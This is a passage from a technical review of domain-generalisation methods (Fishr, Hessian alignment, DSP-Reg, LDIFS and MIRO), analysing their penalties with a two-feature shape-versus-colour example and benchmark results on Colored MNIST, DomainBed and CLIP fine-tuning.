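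In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) also used a mask, to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on worked solutions from a larger one. (They also call their method IGA, but it is unrelated to Koyama and Yamaguchi's.) They rewrote each problem in four settings (mathematics, medicine, law and science) with the same logical structure, and treated the settings as environments. Their mask multiplies each entry of the average gradient by $\exp(-\tau V)$, where $V$ is the variance of that entry across the four settings.

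On unfamiliar problems from the ARB reasoning benchmark, the method reached 79.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for SAND-mask and 65.1% for ERM. Most of the gain over ERM came from the data, since training on the rewritten problems without a mask gave 75.1%. Averaged over three benchmarks, accuracy fell by 4.1 points without the mask, by 2.1 with AND-mask in its place, and by 5.8 when unrelated problems were grouped together. The drop from grouping unrelated problems parallels Fish's random-batch control.

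The mask itself warrants caution. Cheng and colleagues set $\tau=0.5$. With colour's variance of 0.0025 at the start of the two-feature example, the mask would multiply colour's update by 0.9988, which barely changes it. Single entries of a large network's gradient are usually much smaller, so the printed formula should have very little effect unless something rescales the gradients first. The reported drop from switching to AND-mask is also 2.1 points on each of the three benchmarks, and the drop from random grouping is 5.8 points on each. These drops are surprisingly uniform, given that results vary by about half a point between runs.

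"Gradient matching" has a different meaning in work on flat minima. *Domain-Generalization to Improve Learning in Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Anjum, Stockman and colleagues, 2025) uses it for aligning the gradient of the ordinary loss with the gradient after a small disturbance to the weights, with no comparison between environments.

Chen and colleagues give the most general limit on matching average gradients. Their theory assumes that the test environment is a mixture of the training environments, and equal gradients are not enough even then. The two-feature example violates this assumption, since no mixture of A and B makes colour only 10% accurate. If one classifier is optimal in every training environment, its average gradients are all zero and therefore match. For classifiers close to that optimum, the leading term in Chen and colleagues' bound on the extra test loss is the largest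 difference between the environments' Hessians. The risk may rise steeply around the optimum in one environment and stay almost flat in another, and average gradients at the optimum do not show this difference.

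## Matching gradient variances with Fishr

Fishr, the penalty from Ramé and colleagues, compares how widely the gradients of individual training examples spread in each environment. Averaging the gradients removes this information.

### The penalty

Let $g_e^i$ be the gradient of the loss on example $i$ from environment $e$, and $g_e$ the average over the environment's $n_e$ examples. The *gradient variance* is a vector with one entry per weight:

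$$v_e=\frac{1}{n_e-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}(g_e^i-g_e)^2,$$

where the square applies to each entry separately. If a weight's gradients are −1 and +1 on two examples from A, and 0 and 0 on two examples from B, the average gradients agree but the variances are 2 and 0. The Fishr penalty is the mean squared distance of these vectors from their average $\bar v$:

$$\Omega_{\text{Fishr}}=\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^{m}\lVert v_e-\bar v\rVert^2 .$$

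In the two-feature example, when both weights of the logistic model are zero, the gradient of a single example is −0.5 for a feature that agrees with the label and +0.5 for one that disagrees. Shape agrees 75% of the time, so its gradient variance is $0.25-0.25^2=0.1875$ in both environments. Colour's gradient variance is $0.25-0.4^2=0.09$ in A and $0.25-0.3^2=0.16$ in B. These two values are each 0.035 from their average, so the penalty is $0.035^2=0.001225$, all of it from colour.

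If the representation contains only colour, the penalty stays at 0.001225 as the model learns. With a weight $b$ on colour, the gradient is $-\sigma(-b)$ when colour agrees with the label and $+\sigma(b)$ when it disagrees, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. These two values differ by 1 whatever the weight, so the variance for a feature with accuracy $q$ is always $q(1-q)$. Shape is equally accurate in the training environments, so the penalty for shape alone is zero. If the risk is the error rate, shape has a lower penalised objective than colour once $\lambda$ exceeds about 82. If the risk is cross-entropy, the loss Fishr uses to compute gradients, the threshold is about 114.

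The next table compares three models that have access to both features.

| Weights (shape, colour) | Shape variance in A, B | Colour variance in A, B | Penalty | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (0, 0) | 0.188, 0.188 | 0.090, 0.160 | 0.0012 | 0.693 |
| Shape only (1.10, 0) | 0.188, 0.188 | 0.098, 0.137 | 0.0004 | 0.562 |
| ERM solution (1.10, 1.73) | 0.083, 0.134 | 0.082, 0.133 | 0.0013 | 0.354 |

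The shape-only model still has a small penalty because the colour weight has a gradient even when it is unused. The shape-only model's objective is lower than the ERM solution's once $\lambda$ exceeds about 226, and the untrained model's objective is never lower than the shape-only model's. At the ERM solution, a gradient descent step on the penalty increases the weight on shape and reduces the weight on colour. Fish's inner product, by contrast, slowed the learning of shape more than that of colour.

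### Training with single-example gradients

Ordinary training adds up the gradients of a batch and never stores them individually. Ramé and colleagues use BackPACK, a software library that computes them one by one. On large networks they do this only for the final classifier, because the individual gradients of a whole ResNet-50 did not fit in memory. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch from every environment and compute the average risk, as in ERM.
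2. For each example, compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the classifier's weights.
3. Compute the variance of these gradients in each environment and blend it into a running average, $\bar v_e\leftarrow\gamma\bar v_e+(1-\gamma)v_e$.
4. Once the warm-up is over, add $\lambda$ times the penalty to the risk.
5. Update all the weights of the network by gradient descent.

The penalty still affects the earlier layers, because a classifier weight's gradient is the prediction error times a feature, and those layers compute the features. The default settings are $\lambda=1000$, $\gamma=0.95$ and a warm-up of 1,500 steps out of 5,000.

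Restricting the penalty to the last layer may even help. Ramé and colleagues tested this with IGA, which penalises the distance between average gradients. On OfficeHome, IGA's accuracy rose from 56.9% to 67.2% when it matched gradients only in the classifier instead of throughout the network. They suggest that the early layers need to adapt to differences in the pixels.

The running average matters because variances estimated from small batches are noisy. In the two-feature example at zero weights, with 32 examples per environment, sampling error alone gives shape an average penalty of about 0.0007, more than half of colour's true penalty. If the weights change slowly, averaging with $\gamma=0.95$ reduces the noise about as much as using a batch 39 times as large.

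Results on DomainBed's Colored MNIST are consistent with this. In the environment with reversed colours, the running average raised Fishr's accuracy from 34.0% to 58.9%, with settings chosen on the test environment. It also raised V-REx's accuracy from 55.2% to 59.9%, so Fishr had no advantage there when both methods used averaging. On OfficeHome, averaging added 0.7 points to Fishr's accuracy and slightly reduced V-REx's. The warm-up made little difference on either dataset.

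The running average also changes the effective penalty weight. Only the current batch passes gradients back to the network, which would multiply the penalty's gradient by $1-\gamma$. Ramé and colleagues therefore divide the running average by $1-\gamma$, and write that the strength no longer depends on $\gamma$. But the penalty squares the differences, so its gradient is divided by $1-\gamma$ twice, and only one of those divisions is needed to offset the weakening. Once the average has settled, $\gamma=0.95$ makes the penalty's gradient 20 times as strong as the same $\lambda$ would without averaging, and $\gamma=0.99$ makes it 100 times as strong. Anyone who changes $\gamma$ should therefore adjust $\lambda$.

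Fishr has the same loophole as CORAL in the last layer. Halving every feature and doubling the classifier's weights divides the penalty on those weights by 16 without changing the predictions. The penalty on the classifier's offset stays the same, because the offset's gradient is just the prediction error.

### The inconsistency score

The theoretical case for Fishr starts from a score that Parascandolo and colleagues proposed alongside AND-mask. Let $\theta^*$ be the trained weights. Let $N_A^\epsilon$ be the set of weights that a path from $\theta^*$ can reach without changing the risk in A by more than $\epsilon$. The inconsistency score measures how far the risk in another environment can stray within that set:

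$$\mathcal I^\epsilon(\theta^*)=\max_{A,B}\ \max_{\theta\in N_A^\epsilon}\big|R_B(\theta)-R_A(\theta^*)\big| .$$

A high score means that some change to the weights makes almost no difference in A but a large one in B. Parascandolo and colleagues argued that such solutions combine different strategies for different environments, and that good explanations are "hard to vary".

Ramé and colleagues split the score into two parts. They assume that $\theta^*$ is a minimum in every environment and that each risk is quadratic nearby, with Hessian $H_e$. For small $\epsilon$, the score then equals

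$$\max_{A,B}\Big(R_B(\theta^*)-R_A(\theta^*)+\max_{\frac12 d^\top H_Ad\,\le\,\epsilon}\tfrac12 d^\top H_Bd\Big),$$

where $d$ is a change in the weights. The first part is the gap in risk, whose square V-REx penalises. Parascandolo and colleagues had left it out by assuming zero risk in both environments.

The second part depends on curvature. If the Hessians are diagonal, it equals $\epsilon$ times the largest ratio of B's curvature to A's across the weights. Suppose a weight has curvature 0.1 in A and 10 in B. A change that raises the risk in A by 0.01 then raises it in B by 1. Equal risks and equal Hessians minimise the score for a given $\epsilon$.

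The assumption of a common minimum is strong. In the two-feature example, a colour-only model has no common minimum because the best weight on colour differs between A and B. The argument therefore applies to solutions that are already invariant in IRM's sense, and is less informative about how training would reach one.

### From the Hessian to the gradient variance

Computing Hessians during training is expensive, so Ramé and colleagues replace them with gradient variances in four steps.

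1. The *Fisher information matrix* replaces the Hessian. It is the average product $gg^\top$ of single-example gradients when the labels are random draws from the model's own predictions. For a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss, it equals the Hessian exactly.
2. The *empirical Fisher matrix* replaces the true one. It uses the recorded labels instead of the model's draws, which saves a separate gradient calculation for every class.
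3. The covariance of the gradients replaces the empirical Fisher matrix. The two differ only by the product of the average gradient with itself, which vanishes at a minimum.
4. The diagonal of the covariance, which is the gradient variance, replaces the full matrix. For DomainNet's classifier, with 706,905 weights, the full matrix would have about 500 billion entries.

The last two steps made little difference on Colored MNIST. When the penalty was applied to the last layer, test accuracy was 69.5% using the variance, 69.5% without subtracting the average gradient, and 69.1% using the full covariance.

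The second step is the weakest. Ramé and colleagues concede that theory does not fully justify it and that it is valid only under strong assumptions, in particular that the model's predicted probabilities converge to the true ones. They cite evidence that the two matrices have a similar structure up to a scale factor. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) argues that the empirical Fisher matrix does not generally capture curvature, and that the conditions under which it would are unlikely in practice. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) also finds the empirical matrix considerably less useful than the true Fisher matrix as a measure of curvature in optimisation.

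Ramé and colleagues checked the approximation on a network trained with ERM on Colored MNIST. In each training environment, the cosine similarity between the gradient variances and the diagonal of the Hessian was above 0.996 over all weights and above 0.9999 in the classifier.

But cosine similarity ignores size, and Fishr penalises differences in size. At the ERM solution of the two-feature example, the cosine is also above 0.9999 in both environments. The Hessian's diagonal, which gives the curvature for each weight, is 0.105 in A and 0.113 in B, while the gradient variances are about 21% smaller in A (about 0.08) and 18% larger in B (about 0.13). The gap between the variances, which Fishr penalises, is therefore about six times the gap in curvature.

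The discrepancy comes from the labels. The ERM solution's probabilities are correct on the pooled data, but too cautious in A and too confident in B. These errors can be detected with the recorded labels but not with labels drawn from the model.

This weakness in the theory helps Fishr in practice. The Hessian of a linear classifier depends on the features and predictions but not on the labels. For a colour-only model, the Hessian is the same in A and B at every weight, so a penalty that matched true Hessians would not detect colour. At zero weights, the Hessian's diagonal is 0.25 for both features in both environments, and the Fishr penalty comes entirely from the squared average gradients that are subtracted to compute the variance.

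### A weighted form of V-REx

A second argument from Ramé and colleagues explains more of Fishr's behaviour. For a binary classifier with prediction $\hat y$, label $y$ (0 or 1) and features $z$, the gradient is $\hat y-y$ for the offset and $(\hat y-y)z_k$ for the weight on feature $k$. Without subtracting the averages, the variances are

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat y-y)^2\big]\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb E\big[(\hat y-y)^2z_k^2\big].$$

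The first is the model's mean squared error, so matching it across environments is V-REx with squared error in place of cross-entropy. The second weights each example's squared error by the square of a feature. If a feature is 1 when an image contains stripes and 0 otherwise, Fishr compares the total squared error on striped images, divided by the number of all images, across environments. This comparison is more detailed than V-REx's, but it also changes if striped images become more common while the model's average error on them stays the same.

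In the two-feature example, squaring a feature always gives 1, so the uncentred variances for shape and colour both equal the mean squared error.

The link to V-REx suggests that noisier labels in one environment should cause trouble for Fishr too. In the earlier case where shape is wrong 25% of the time in A and 35% in B, a shape-only model has a penalty of 0.0004, compared with 0.0012 for a colour-only model. Fishr therefore separates the two features, which V-REx could not. But with cross-entropy as the risk, the shape-only model never has the lowest objective among models that keep one feature or none. The colour-only model has the lowest until $\lambda$ reaches about 221, and the model with no features does beyond that.

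### Results on Colored MNIST

Ramé and colleagues kept the network and settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had tuned for IRM, and changed only the penalty. The penalty weight jumps to about 91,000 at epoch 190 of 501. Each batch contains a whole environment, so this version needs no running average.

| Method | Training | Test | Test digits in grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.0% | 71.0% |
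| IRM | 71.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
| V-REx | 71.7% | 67.2% | 68.6% |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6% | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Fishr, classifier only | 71.0% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Fishr, all layers except the classifier | 65.6% | 73.8% | 70.0% |

Fishr did better than V-REx and IRM with settings tuned for IRM, although that tuning had used the test environment. A model that ignored colour would score about the same in all three columns. The version of Fishr with the highest test accuracy, 73.8%, was more accurate with reversed colours than with grey digits, and less accurate in training, so it had probably learned to use colour in the opposite direction. The other two versions came closer to ignoring colour.

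The greyscale column also shows that the ERM network had learned shape as well as any of the other networks had, but it relied on colour when colour was present.

Fishr made the environments agree in the ways the theory predicts. The table compares the ERM and Fishr networks at the end of training.

| Squared difference between training environments | ERM | Fishr |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient variances | 1.6 | 0.000041 |
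| Risks | 0.01 | 0.0000038 |
| Hessian diagonals | 0.29 | 0.00027 |

The Hessians came closer together even though the penalty never used them. This does not prove that matching Hessians caused the gain in accuracy, because the risks converged at the same time and V-REx gets most of the gain by matching risks alone. When Ramé and colleagues removed the random label flips, V-REx and Fishr on the classifier both reached 95.3% test accuracy, compared with 91.8% for ERM and 82.2% for IRM.

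The Fishr paper also tests the method on the linear problem with four binary features that Shi and colleagues had used for Fish. Both methods scored 93% in training and at test, but Fishr relied less on a borderline decision. The score for the pattern that decides the result was close to zero under Fish and about 1.4, or a probability of 80%, under Fishr.

To compare matching variances with matching averages, Ramé and colleagues gave IGA, which matches average gradients, the same running average, warm-up and restriction to the classifier as Fishr. In DomainBed's reversed-colour environment, matching averages gave 50.0% accuracy, matching variances 58.9% and matching both 66.3%. On OfficeHome the figures were 67.2%, 68.2% and 68.3%. These figures all use settings chosen on the test environment. With settings chosen on the training environments, every version scored about 10% on the reversed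 colours. The wider DomainBed results also depend heavily on how settings are chosen.

### Cost

Ramé and colleagues found that Fishr used slightly more time and memory than ERM with a ResNet-50. The increases were 2.7% in time and 0.2% in memory on PACS, and 6.5% in time and 7.0% in memory on DomainNet, whose 345 classes require a larger classifier.

Later measurements are much higher. Chen and colleagues used a small vision transformer and found that Fishr needed about twice as much memory as ERM. Each step took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long on photographs and other full-sized images, and 3.3 times as long on the two MNIST datasets. They warn that their timings also depended on the state of the hardware. CORAL only adds a calculation to ERM but used slightly less memory, so the memory figures may also reflect differences in the code. The mathematics of Fishr adds little overhead, but it is worth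 measuring the overhead of a particular implementation before relying on the 2.7% figure.

### Aligning Hessians directly

If the aim is to match curvature, one can estimate the Hessians instead of using gradient variances. Hemati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, did this for the final classifier. Their theory considers every classifier whose training risk is within $\delta_S$ of the minimum, and asks how much worse such a classifier could do in a new environment. They assume that both environments have the same best classifier, and that the training risk curves upwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction. The extra loss is then at most about

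$$\frac{\delta_S}{\mu}\,\lVert H_T-H_S\rVert_2,$$

where $H_S$ and $H_T$ are the Hessians in the training and new environments, and the norm is the largest curvature of their difference in any direction. (Their published bound has a different power of $\delta_S$, because the proof omits a square root. Chen and colleagues' version has the power given here.)

Hemati and colleagues proposed two penalties, each combined with IGA's penalty on average gradients. The first, HGP, matches the product of the Hessian and the gradient, which takes only one extra pass through the network. Its weakness is that the product fades to zero as training converges. The second uses Hutchinson's method to estimate the Hessian's diagonal. It multiplies the Hessian by a vector $r$ of random signs, then multiplies each entry of the result by the same sign again:

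$$r_i(Hr)_i=H_{ii}+\sum_{j\ne i}H_{ij}r_ir_j .$$

The sum averages to zero over many random vectors, leaving the diagonal. Hemati and colleagues used 100 vectors per environment.

The two-feature example requires the gradient term, because the Hessian alone does not distinguish A from B when the model uses only colour. On PACS, with sketches as the test environment, the Hessian term mattered more. Accuracy was 81.4% with both terms, 79.4% with the Hessian term alone and 77.0% with the gradient term alone. This is consistent with PACS having mainly diversity shift, where matching features without labels can help.

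Hemati and colleagues also tested the methods on a version of Colored MNIST with label shift, where 95% of the examples in each environment came from one class.

| Method | Standard: training | Standard: test | Label shift: training | Label shift: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.0% | 86.4% | 16.7% |
| V-REx | 71.7% | 67.2% | 83.3% | 35.1% |
| Fishr | 71.0% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 35.5% |
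| HGP | 71.0% | 69.4% | 83.0% | 30.0% |
| Hutchinson | 61.7% | 74.0% | 79.4% | 47.7% |

On the standard version, Hutchinson's test accuracy of 74.0% is close to the ceiling of 75%, but its training accuracy is 12 points lower. The network had probably reversed its use of colour instead of ignoring it, as with Fishr's 73.8%. Under label shift, Hutchinson was clearly ahead but still less accurate than guessing. Ramé and colleagues had argued that gradient methods, unlike feature matching, take account of labels by design, but Fishr still did poorly under label shift.

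Hutchinson averaged 68.5% on four DomainBed datasets of real images, compared with 67.7% for CORAL and 66.6% for ERM. Hemati and colleagues found that it took about four times as long as ERM on Colored MNIST, and Chen and colleagues found that it took about 20 times as long on PACS.

Chen and colleagues removed the random vectors. For a linear classifier, the Hessian of one example has an exact formula in terms of its features $x$ and predicted probabilities $p$:

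$$H=\big(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)\otimes xx^\top,$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. Their method, CMA, matches these exact Hessians along with the average gradients. It took about twice as long as ERM on PACS in its faster version. On OfficeHome, with 65 classes, that version needed about 75 GB of memory, and a slower version needed 13.7 GB.

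CMA and Fishr performed similarly. Across five DomainBed datasets, with settings chosen on the test environment, average accuracy was 71.5% for CMA, 71.2% for Fishr and 69.2% for ERM. Much of the two methods' lead over ERM came from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, the lead was about 1.0 point for CMA and 0.7 for Fishr.

Chen and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on fixed features and measured accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples. Fishr beat ERM on Waterbirds, which has bird photographs with misleading backgrounds (86.1% against 84.6%), and on MultiNLI, which has sentence pairs (71.6% against 68.8%). It did worse than ERM on CelebA, which has celebrity faces (69.6% against 72.2%), where CMA reached 74.2%. Exact Hessians therefore had no consistent advantage over gradient variances.

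Chen and colleagues classify Fishr as Hessian matching, but Hemati and colleagues list it as matching losses and feature-weighted losses, and none of the quantities in the Hessian. In the two-feature example, most of Fishr's penalty at the ERM solution comes from prediction errors that the Hessian does not contain, which supports Hemati and colleagues' classification.

### DSP-Reg

Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DSP-Reg*, use similar statistics in a different way. For each weight $k$, they compute the mean squared gradient $s_k^e$ in every environment, which is Fishr's variance without subtracting the average. They then divide the standard deviation of these values across environments by their mean:

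$$c_k=\frac{\operatorname{sd}_e(s_k^e)}{\operatorname{mean}_e(s_k^e)} .$$

A weight with values of 0.01 and 0.02 has the same $c_k$ as one with values of 0.1 and 0.2, whereas the second would contribute 100 times as much to Fishr's penalty. DSP-Reg updates $c_k$ every two epochs and adds the penalty

$$\Omega_{\text{DSP}}=\sum_kc_k\left(\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta_k}\right)^2,$$

where $R$ is the risk on a batch that mixes the environments. Fishr reduces the difference between environments directly. DSP-Reg uses that difference only to decide which gradients to penalise.

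At the ERM solution, the gradient of the pooled risk is zero for every weight, so the penalty is also zero and no value of $\lambda$ would make another solution better. In practice, gradients from small batches are never exactly zero, so the penalty discourages weights whose gradients vary from batch to batch. The coefficients don't help in the two-feature example either, because shape and colour have the same squared gradient on every example. This makes $c_k$ always equal for the two weights, at about 0.23 at the ERM solution.

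The reported results are nevertheless good. With settings chosen on the training environments, DSP-Reg averaged 66.7% accuracy over five datasets (PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet). ERM averaged 63.3%, CORAL 64.5% and the best earlier methods in the comparison 66.3%. Han and colleagues did not include Fishr, which averaged 64.0% on the same datasets in Ramé and colleagues' own results. On PACS, DSP-Reg's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.8% when every $c_k$ was 1, and to 85.7% when the coefficients stayed at their initial values. ERM scored 85.5%, so nearly all of the gain over ERM came from updating the coefficients during training.

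Han and colleagues report that DSP-Reg slowed training by only 3.4%, which they attribute to the penalty reusing gradients from the main loss. But minimising a squared gradient requires second derivatives, and computing those for the whole network normally takes at least another backward pass. So small a slowdown is hard to explain unless the code differs from the published algorithm. The gains were measured on real images with mainly diversity shift. Han and colleagues did not test DSP-Reg on Colored MNIST, where it would do little better than ERM according to the two-feature calculation.

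## Keeping features close to a pre-trained model with LDIFS

LDIFS, the penalty from Mukhoti and colleagues, compares a network during fine-tuning with a frozen copy of its pre-trained version. It needs no environment labels, so it works even if all the training data come from one source.

### Concept forgetting

Mukhoti and colleagues mainly used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and captions from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which are pre-trained to give similar feature vectors to an image and its caption. A user can then classify an image without further training by finding the class name whose text features are closest to the image's features (*zero-shot* classification). Fine-tuning on labelled examples usually gives higher accuracy on a particular task.

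But a CLIP model fine-tuned on satellite images gets worse at telling traffic signs or textures apart. Mukhoti and colleagues call this *concept forgetting*. To measure it, they use a *linear probe*: they freeze the image encoder, train a logistic regression on its features with labelled data from some dataset $D$, and record the test accuracy $\mathcal{A}_{\text{LP}}$. The measure of forgetting is the change in this accuracy,

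$$\Delta_{\text{LP}}(D)=\mathcal{A}_{\text{LP}}(\text{fine-tuned},D)-\mathcal{A}_{\text{LP}}(\text{pre-trained},D),$$

where $D$ is not the dataset used for fine-tuning. A negative value means forgetting. They preferred this to zero-shot accuracy because fine-tuning can move the image features away from the text features without making the classes any harder to separate.

### Distance in weights and distance in features

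An older penalty, L2SP, keeps the image encoder's weights $\theta$ close to their pre-trained values $\theta_0$:

$$\Omega_{\text{L2SP}}=\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2 .$$

Closeness in weights is a poor guide to closeness in behaviour. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes none of the network's outputs but can move the weights a long way. Conversely, a change of 0.01 in a weight whose input is usually around 100 shifts the result by 1. LDIFS measures the behaviour itself, on the $N$ training inputs:

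$$\Omega_{\text{LDIFS}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\Phi_\theta(x_i)-\Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i)\rVert^2 .$$

The vector $\Phi$ joins features from five points spread through the encoder. Each point supplies 38,400 numbers in the CLIP model that Mukhoti and colleagues used most, and they scale these numbers to a vector of length 1. The squared distance at each point is therefore $2-2\cos\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the old and new features. Multiplying all the features at one point by a constant does not change the penalty, so a network cannot lower the LDIFS penalty by shrinking its features, as it can with CORAL or Fishr.

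The penalty is strict at its usual weight of $\lambda=10$. If the cosine similarity falls to 0.99 at all five points, the objective rises by 1.0, which is large for a cross-entropy loss. Penalising only the last layer was much less effective because the earlier features still drifted.

LDIFS directly constrains features only on the fine-tuning data. But Mukhoti and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on satellite images, the features of everyday photographs and traffic signs also stayed close to the originals. *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead applies the penalty to generic images unrelated to the fine-tuning task. It uses only the last layer because using more would have required too many computing resources at its larger scale.

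### Results on ten tasks

Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, separately on ten image datasets. The table shows two of them, EuroSAT (satellite images of land use) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). "Change elsewhere" is the average $\Delta_{\text{LP}}$ over eight other datasets, in percentage points. The classifier started either from the text features of the class names or from a linear probe on the fine-tuning task.

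| Penalty | Starting classifier | EuroSAT accuracy | Change elsewhere | SVHN accuracy | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Class names | 98.8% | −5.72 | 97.3% | −11.12 |
| None | Linear probe | 98.9% | −3.75 | 97.5% | −8.73 |
| L2SP | Linear probe | 98.2% | −0.85 | 96.5% | −2.11 |
| LDIFS | Class names | 98.5% | +0.92 | 97.0% | −0.68 |
| LDIFS | Linear probe | 98.2% | +1.32 | 97.0% | −0.29 |

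The largest differences, from −5.72 to +1.32 on EuroSAT and from −11.12 to −0.29 on SVHN, reflect both the penalty and a better starting classifier. When both methods start from a linear probe, LDIFS gains 5.1 points on EuroSAT and 8.4 on SVHN, which is still most of each difference.

The averages also hide some losses. After fine-tuning on SVHN with LDIFS, accuracy fell by up to 2.9 points on five of the eight other datasets, but a gain of 6.2 points on traffic signs nearly cancelled the losses. Fine-tuning on MNIST gave an average gain of 2.6 points, but most of it came from a 16.8-point gain on SVHN, which also consists of digits. The average gain on the other seven datasets was 0.6 points.

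Forgetting looks worse when measured by zero-shot accuracy, which doesn't involve training a new classifier, than by linear-probe accuracy. Fine-tuning on MNIST with LDIFS left linear-probe accuracy on EuroSAT unchanged but cut zero-shot accuracy there by 12.6 points. LDIFS still greatly reduced the loss in zero-shot accuracy. After fine-tuning on SVHN, zero-shot accuracy on the other eight datasets fell by an average of 2.7 points with LDIFS and 25.4 points without it. Fine-tuning started from a linear probe in both cases.

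WiSE-FT, a simpler method that averages the weights of the pre-trained and fine-tuned models after training, recovers part of the benefit of LDIFS. With fine-tuning on EuroSAT, it improved the average change on five other datasets from −4.1 to −0.8 points without a penalty, and from +1.2 to +2.0 points with LDIFS, so the two methods can be combined.

In *Proxy-FDA*, Huang, Seto and colleagues (2025) argue that matching every feature vector is stricter than necessary. Their penalty preserves which images are neighbours in feature space, and adds synthetic features to make up for limited data. Over the same ten fine-tuning tasks, accuracy on other tasks changed by an average of +1.54 points with Proxy-FDA, +0.86 with LDIFS, +0.29 with L2SP and −2.59 with no penalty. Accuracy on the fine-tuning task averaged 91.8% for Proxy-FDA, 91.7% for LDIFS and 90.7% for L2SP. The figures for the older methods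 match those of Mukhoti and colleagues to two decimals, so they are probably not a separate replication. On EuroSAT, Proxy-FDA moved the features further than LDIFS did but caused less forgetting, so squared distance is only a rough measure of lost knowledge.

### The two features under LDIFS

A linear probe learns from labelled examples of the new task, which are unavailable in domain generalisation. The two-feature example shows how much difference those labels make.

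Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers, one for shape and one for colour. LDIFS applies only to this layer, and the classifier on top is free to change.

If the pre-trained encoder represents shape and colour equally, keeping both features incurs no LDIFS penalty and gives the lowest cross-entropy, 0.354, so this is the best solution at every $\lambda$. The classifier then gives colour a weight of 1.73 and shape 1.10, as in ERM, and is 10% accurate at test. LDIFS preserves the shape feature but does not make the classifier rely on it. $\Delta_{\text{LP}}$ would not reveal this problem, because a linear probe trained on labels from the test environment could reverse the sign of the colour weight and would be 90% accurate.

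The penalty helps if the pre-trained encoder represents only shape. Adding colour at the same strength as shape turns every feature vector by 45 degrees, which gives a penalty of $2-\sqrt2\approx0.59$. Adding colour also lowers the cross-entropy by 0.208, so the shape-only encoder has the lower objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.36.

The model could get round this by adding colour in the encoder at a tenth of shape's strength and multiplying it by about 17 in the classifier. At $\lambda=10$ the penalty then adds only 0.10 to the loss, less than the 0.208 reduction from using colour. The penalty does not prevent such a large classifier weight, though weight decay or a small learning rate may.

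If the pre-trained encoder represents only colour, the penalty can also keep the model from learning shape. Adding shape at equal strength lowers the cross-entropy by just 0.068, so the colour-only encoder has the lower total loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.12.

| Pre-trained features | Features kept under a strong penalty | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | Both | 85% | 10% |
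| Shape only | Shape | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only | Colour | 85% | 10% |

(The last two rows assume that the encoder adds a feature at full strength or not at all.)

For LDIFS to help under correlation shift, then, the pre-trained model has to represent the invariant feature and represent the spurious one weakly or not at all. Diversity shift requires less. A pre-trained model may recognise dogs in both photographs and sketches, and fine-tuning on photographs alone may damage the features that handle sketches. A penalty that limits this damage could help on sketches even if nothing leads the classifier to rely on one feature over another.

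### Tests in new environments

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) groups penalties for fine-tuning CLIP by whether they limit changes in weights, features or outputs. It judges them by accuracy on both the fine-tuning task and related data with a different distribution. Besides the fine-tuning task, Mukhoti and colleagues tested only on datasets with different classes, so their results measure retained knowledge rather than robustness on the same task.

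The best evidence comes from a close relative of LDIFS. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models*, imagined an "oracle" encoder $f^*$ that works in every environment. Their method, MIRO, aims for features that share as much information as possible with the oracle's. Since nobody has an oracle, they substitute the pre-trained encoder $f^0$. The bound that justifies this subtracts a multiple of

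$$\sup_x\lVert f^*(x)-f^0(x)\rVert,$$

the largest distance between the features of the oracle and those of the pre-trained model. Fine-tuning cannot reduce this distance, so the guarantee is weak if the pre-trained model is far from the ideal.

Like LDIFS, MIRO compares features from several layers and needs no environment labels. For each feature $z_k$ and its pre-trained value $z_k^0$, the penalty is

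$$\log\sigma_k^2+\frac{\mathbb{E}(z_k-z_k^0)^2}{\sigma_k^2},$$

where training also adjusts the variance $\sigma_k^2$. For fixed features, the best variance equals the average squared difference $d_k$, which reduces the penalty to $\log d_k+1$. Its slope is $1/d_k$, so MIRO holds a feature tightly while it is close to its original value and more loosely once it has moved away. Cha and colleagues found that the learned variances grew towards the output. The network mostly preserved its early layers and adapted the later ones.

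They tested MIRO on five DomainBed datasets (PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet), with settings chosen on the training environments.

| Pre-trained model | Pre-training images | ERM | MIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 64.2% | 65.9% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 400 million (web) | 61.1% | 73.7% |
| SWAG RegNet | 3.6 billion (Instagram) | 68.0% | 74.1% |

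With the ResNet-50, L2SP scored 63.6%, slightly below ERM, so keeping the weights close to their pre-trained values did not help with this model. MIRO's benefit depended on the pre-trained model. A larger $\lambda$ helped with CLIP and SWAG, but with ImageNet pre-training it tended to reduce accuracy on cartoons and sketches, which are rare in ImageNet.

MIRO sometimes helped even when the pre-training data poorly matched the task. On the tissue images of Camelyon17, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs, it raised the ResNet-50's average accuracy from 94.9% to 95.6%.

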